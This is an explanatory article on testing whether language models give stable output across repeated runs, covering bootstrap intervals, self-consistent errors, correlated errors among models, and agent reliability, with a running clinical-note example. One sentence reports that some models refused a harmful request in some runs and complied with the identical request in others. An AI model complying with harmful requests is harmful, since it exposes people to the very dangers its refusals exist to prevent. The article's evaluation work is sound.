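Twenty notes on Russell make 190 pairs, but each note appears in 19 of them. If one note has the wrong interval and the other 19 have the right one, that single error makes 19 pairs disagree. Treating the pairs as 190 independent observations would put the chance that two notes disagree at 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14%. But the data contain only one error in 20 runs, which is compatible with error rates from 0.1% to 25%. If the model's errors always give the same wrong interval, the chance that two notes disagree could be anywhere from 0.3% to 37%.

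Pooling runs from different inputs causes a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues had 495 runs per model and prompt, and treating them as independent gave confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With corrected intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of models were too close to separate.

They calculated those intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. For 112 patients, the tester draws 112 times at random, putting each patient back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then averages the stability scores of the drawn patients and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages forms the confidence interval. Each patient's notes stay together, so that ten notes on one patient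 don't count as ten patients.

Zhou and colleagues also redrew the runs within each problem. When a tester does this with pairs, a run can be drawn twice and compared with itself. With ten runs per patient, this would happen in about a tenth of the new pairs, and leaving them in would make the model look more stable than it is. If the tester only wants to know how stable the notes on Russell are, there are no other patients to draw, so the tester redraws only the runs.

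To compare two models, the tester should use the same drawn patients for both. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that the same prompts are often hard for different models. Drawing separate patients for each model would add differences between patients to the difference between models, making the interval too wide.

### Mean, median and worst pair

Two models can have the same average stability and very different risks. Suppose a tester measures fact-level agreement between notes on ten patients:

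| | Mean | Median | Least stable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 95% agreement on every patient | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Model B: 100% on nine patients, 50% on the tenth | 95% | 100% | 50% |

The mean doesn't distinguish the models, and the median makes the one with the serious problem look better. The median is still useful for describing a typical patient, but it shouldn't be the only number reported.

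The lowest score among all pairs of notes would reveal Model B's problem. Like worst-at-*k*, though, it can only fall as runs are added, so it can be compared only between tests with the same number of runs and patients. The lowest score may also be a scoring mistake, so someone should read the two notes that received it.

The most informative summary is the full distribution of scores, with one score per patient. A chart with a dot for each of the ten patients would show that Model B fails on one of them. If there are too many patients for a chart, a tester can report the share of patients whose notes contradict each other at least once.

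As in the knee-replacement study, similar totals can hide variation. Cunha and Macedo had GPT-5 write 258 small test cases for 43 software requirements in each of three runs. The runs produced 247, 251 and 246 valid cases, and Cunha and Macedo conclude that randomness had no significant effect on overall effectiveness. But only 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid cases in all three runs, and even for those, the cases themselves may have differed.

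### Three rounds of clinical quotations

A larger study of newer models has the same limitation. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions that can be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to support every claim with a word-for-word quote. The main score is the share of claims with an accurate quote that fully supports them, as judged by DeepSeek V4 Flash.

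The team ran everything three times at the models' default temperatures, with the same guideline passages each time. These are the scores for five of the models:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.0% | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.3% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 43.4% | 43.2% |

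The main conclusion holds in every round. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotes to at least 98% of its claims but fully supported fewer than half. Small differences between models are less reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 1.5 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the first round and 9.5 points behind in the second.

The main text uses only the first round, which had the lowest score of the three for ten of the 14 models. If the order of the rounds didn't matter, about five models would be expected to score lowest in the first round. For ten models, the first round also had the highest share of claims with at least partial support. The judge therefore seems to have chosen "partially supported" more often in that round, which suggests that the judging changed as well as the answers. Zhang and colleagues could test this by having the judge regrade the first round's answers.

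The totals also don't show whether the models supported the same claims in each round. The models wrote new answers every time, so the number of claims changed. Claude Opus 5 made 673 claims in the second round and 662 in the third, with about 43% fully supported in each. To measure stability, the team would have to match claims across rounds or at least compare the scores for each question.

### What to report

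Readers can judge a stability test, and repeat it, if the report includes:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs
- the full prompt and system prompt, and whether each run had a fresh session
- the temperature, reasoning effort and output limit, including any setting the model rejected
- the number of inputs, the number of runs per input, and all failed or repeated requests
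- the method of comparing texts, with the encoder or checklist and an estimate of the scorer's own errors
- the mean, the median and the distribution across inputs, with contradictions counted separately
- confidence intervals from resampling whole inputs, and an upper bound for any serious error that never appeared
- the outputs themselves, if privacy allows

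## Does stable output mean good output?

A well-run stability test measures only whether a model repeats itself. Repetition and quality can combine in four ways, shown here with ten notes on Russell:

| Case | What the ten notes contain |
|---|---|
| Stable and right | All ten: "oxycodone every six to eight hours" |
| Stable and wrong | All ten: "oxycodone every four hours" |
| Unstable but always acceptable | Five: "return in one to two weeks". Five: "follow-up in 7 to 14 days" |
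| Unstable and sometimes wrong | Eight: "every six to eight hours". Two: "every four hours" |

Comparing runs with each other can't show whether stable output is right or wrong. It can distinguish changes in wording from changes in facts, but only if the method compares facts as well as wording. The doses in a clinical note may be stable while its wording varies, so it is better to classify individual facts than whole texts.

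Broadwater found that some models refused a harmful request in some runs and complied with the identical request in others. Models with similar scores in a three-run benchmark had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two over many more runs.

### Why dependable use needs stability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline that uses an AI agent (a model that can take actions) to handle refunds. If the agent approves the same request three times out of five, customers with identical cases get different treatment, and the airline may be liable.

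Stability also makes failures easier to manage. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with a score called outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂<sub>t</sub>* is the share of runs in which the agent completes task *t*. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Another has a 60% chance of success on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but with many runs the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04. The steady agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to people. (With five runs per task, the number in the study, the erratic agent would average about 0.23, because a few runs often lean one way by chance.)

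An agent that fails every task also scores 1 for consistency. Stability makes errors easier to find but not rarer, and someone still has to check for them. If a model always misreads a certain phrase, the same error will appear in the note of every patient whose doctor uses that phrase, and generating a second note won't reveal it.

The argument is strongest for facts with one right value. A clinic can't rely on a model for the interval between doses if the interval changes from run to run. The argument is much weaker for a letter explaining the kidney stone to Russell, which could begin with his pain, the scan or the treatment. If every version is accurate and clear, the clinic can depend on the model without knowing which version it will get. Every run has to be acceptable, but the runs need to agree only on some parts of the text.

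### When agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between runs can be evidence that an answer is right, because a question often has many possible wrong answers but only one right one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over eight alternatives. Two runs will both be right 36% of the time and will give the same wrong answer only 2% of the time. So if they agree, the answer is 95% likely to be right.

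If a model is right on 60% of runs and always gives the same answer when it is wrong, two runs will both give that wrong answer 16% of the time, and an answer they agree on is only 69% likely to be right. If the model instead gives a fixed answer to each question and is right on 60% of questions, all runs agree, but the agreed answer is still 60% likely to be right, the same as the answer from a single run.

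Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats in every run. For each question, they took one answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5, then checked whether all 16 had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but they made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, repeating a prompt will reveal a shrinking share of models' errors.

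The team then tested methods of finding errors, scoring each by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Much of this drop follows from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have no entropy. Asking the model whether its own answer was true also scored 0.09 to 0.15 lower on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that drop.

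### Does a second model help?

A different model may not share the error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These figures are compatible. The 9.6% includes questions that the larger Llama model got right, while the 87% covers only models that failed. A multiple-choice test also offers only a few wrong options. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, but it could also arise if weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

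Asking the same model again usually helps even less than asking a different one. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a program was correct. They estimated the correlation between errors, from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect match. For repeated runs of one model at temperature 0.7, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. For open models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6.

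Their formula gives the error that remains when a majority vote includes an unlimited number of equally good models:

$$\varepsilon^{\infty} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here *p* is each model's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the vote is still wrong about 14% of the time. If the errors were independent, the vote's error rate would approach zero.

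*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also argues that the decisive advantage of polling different models is that their errors are less correlated. But stronger models don't necessarily have more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.21 in a group of ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56. By the same formula, ten judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

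### From short answers to long texts

Agreement between runs is useful evidence that an individual claim in a long text is true. *IUQ* had six models write biographies and scored each claim by the share of other runs that supported it. At separating true claims from false ones, this method scored 0.833 on average, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for three methods based on token probabilities. It worked least well for GPT-4o (0.732), which was also the model least likely to contradict its own claims when asked about them separately. This fits the pattern in short answers, where the errors of better models are harder to find by repetition, but one model is weak evidence. Bouchard and colleagues found that using such scores to guide the final text was highly effective at making long answers more factual.

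Long texts can also hide uncertainty that short answers reveal. In one of *IUQ*'s examples, the model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Each sentence is consistent with the one before, and other runs produce similar biographies. But when asked only about the profession, in a new session, the model gives inconsistent answers.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to clinical notes. When a model writes a biography, it relies on what it learned in training, and its guesses may vary between runs if it doesn't know a fact. For a clinical note, the facts are in the transcript, so errors are more likely to come from misreading or omitting something. The model can misread an ambiguous phrase the same way in every run, and if all ten notes omit a fact, there is no claim about it to check.

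Similarity between whole texts is weaker evidence still, and in the test by Shyr and colleagues it had no correlation with diagnostic accuracy.

### Copies and variations

*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) tested whether a high similarity score can mean different things for different models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote exercise programmes for the same six fictional people as in Lee's study of Gemini alone, this time at temperature 0. Each model ran 20 times per person, producing 360 texts in total.

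| Model | Mean cosine | Different texts out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 120 (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 33 (27.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.903 | 84 (70%) |

Lee concludes that GPT-4.1 varied its wording but kept its content stable, whereas Gemini's high score came from duplicated text rather than consistent reasoning.

The warning about averages is sound, because two models can have the same average similarity but vary in different ways. For the woman with knee arthritis and a risk of falls, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both had a mean cosine of 0.984. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 different but similar programmes, while Gemini produced only two different texts. Gemini's mean and standard deviation (0.048) fit a split of 19 identical programmes and one that had a cosine of about 0.84 with the rest.

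The claim about reasoning is much weaker. Temperature 0 is meant to produce identical texts, whether the model reasons well, badly or not at all. GPT-4.1's varied texts are therefore the unexpected result, and rounding differences on the server could explain them. When Lee repeated the test for the woman with arthritis, Gemini produced 11 different texts instead of two. A change in server load could cause that without any change in how the model reasons.

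The counts of different texts are also based on exercise programmes that Claude extracted from each raw output, and this step could have removed or added differences. Lee checked a tenth of the extractions by hand, and the gap between 27.5% and 100% is probably too large to come from extraction alone.

GPT-4.1's content wasn't entirely stable either. In the 80 programmes for the four people with medical conditions, it set aerobic exercise at moderate intensity in 12 (15%) and at low intensity in nearly all the rest. Each person had 20 programmes, so at least one person must have got moderate intensity in some runs and low in others.

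There is still a good reason to find GPT-4.1's results more informative. If 20 differently worded programmes have the same content, that content has stayed the same despite 20 small disturbances. Nineteen copies provide little more evidence than one about what would happen at another setting. In the earlier study, at temperature 1.0, Gemini's mean cosine over the same six people was about 0.90, and the intensity of its programmes varied.

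Gemini also repeated an omission. At temperature 0, 17 of its 20 programmes for the woman with high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity gave too little information to classify the resistance training, compared with five of 20 at temperature 1.0. If the model hadn't changed between the studies, temperature 0 made its output more repetitive and less complete. Its safety score stayed almost perfect because it measured only whether the text included warnings and similar advice.

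### Changing the input

Lee worries that a model with such repetitive output might give different patients the same programme. Repeating one prompt can't test this, but Lee's results are somewhat reassuring. In Gemini's programmes for the four people with medical conditions, all the resistance training that could be classified was low intensity. For the two healthy adults, 95% of it was moderate and the rest high. Gemini evidently distinguished sick people from healthy ones, but the study doesn't show whether it would respond to a single important detail.

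The missing control is to change one detail that should alter the text and, separately, one that shouldn't. Suppose a tester edits Russell's transcript so that the doctor prescribes oxycodone every twelve hours. In another copy, the tester changes only a remark about the weather. Each version gets ten runs, and these are the intervals in the notes:

| | Original | New interval | New weather remark |
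|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6–8 hours in all ten | 12 hours in all ten | 6–8 hours in all ten |
| Model B | 6–8 hours in all ten | 6–8 hours in all ten | 6–8 hours in all ten |
| Model C | 6–8 hours in all ten | 12 hours in all ten | 6–8 hours in seven, missing in three |

An ordinary stability test would give all three models a perfect score on this fact. Model B does not use the interval the doctor stated, perhaps filling in one that was common in its training data, so its notes on the original transcript were correct only by luck. Model C uses the stated interval, but irrelevant details also affect its output.

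The tester should decide in advance what ought to change, then compare the results fact by fact, including the facts that should stay the same. If changing the interval also makes Russell's family history disappear from the note, the model has responded to the change but dropped information it should have kept.

Lee published the prompt and all six patient descriptions, so this control would be easy to add. For example, the woman with arthritis has had one fall. An expert could say how her balance exercises should differ if she had never fallen, and a tester could delete the fall from her description and check whether the exercises change that way. Testing one relevant and one irrelevant change per patient would require 240 more programmes from each model. The results would show whether a model uses the details it is given, which matters more to a patient than whether its repeated texts count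 as reasoning or duplication.

### When sameness is a fault

Someone who asks for ideas usually wants different ones the second time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests made to chatbots, of which 15.2% involved brainstorming. They gave 100 such requests to 25 models and took 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1.0. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8.

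Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. Asking another model may therefore add less variety than a user expects.

Jiang and colleagues compared the average similarity of 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by answers to unrelated requests, though they now say that this comparison only illustrates the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of paired answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. These pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often,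 so they were still more similar than the baseline pairs, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues got a clearer result by having a model label what each metaphor compared time to, then counting the labels. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers were strongly concentrated on one idea, with many rare alternatives.

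Neither study has a human comparison, so we don't know whether people would do better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might repeat it too.

Changing the prompt can reduce the repetition. Asking for something unusual, for example by telling the model it is a poet known for startling images, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. Haase and colleagues likewise found that the prompt affected originality more than repeated runs did.

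Similarity between runs does no harm to a person who asks once. It matters when that person asks again, or when thousands of people ask the same thing and all get the same idea. A test of a brainstorming tool should therefore count the distinct, usable ideas across runs instead of rewarding agreement.

Someone who asks a model for advice on drinking more water might welcome new suggestions each time, but a warning about their medication should appear every time they need it. A tester can mark the facts and warnings that must stay the same and let the suggestions vary. A single similarity score for the whole text would not distinguish a useful new suggestion from a dangerous omission, such as a missing warning.

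### Stability as one part of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their tests are for agents, but the same questions apply to a clinical note:

| Dimension | Question | Example for Russell's note |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same request give the same result? | Ten runs give the same interval |
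| Robustness | Does the system cope with faults and harmless changes? | Rewording a heading doesn't remove a drug |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its accuracy? | It marks an unclear dose as uncertain |
| Safety | How severe are its failures? | It may omit a minor detail, but not change a dose |

Predictability can partly make up for low consistency. If a model marks the interval as uncertain in two notes out of ten, a doctor knows where to check. But the marks have to separate right statements from wrong ones. If a model reports 70% confidence in every statement, about 70% of them may be correct, but the doctor can't tell which ones to check.

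Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, with five runs per task. Accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. Calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) and safety improved noticeably, while consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, as Llama 3.2-1B was in the clinical-note test. Larger models may vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

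A program can check the outcomes of both sets of tasks, so the scores don't transfer directly to long texts. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 where they could, and warn that this may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher setting to do their best work.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent acting alone needs to be more reliable than an assistant whose work a person reviews. A doctor who reads every note before signing it provides such a review, but doctors are more likely to catch an odd statement than a plausible one such as "oxycodone every four hours".
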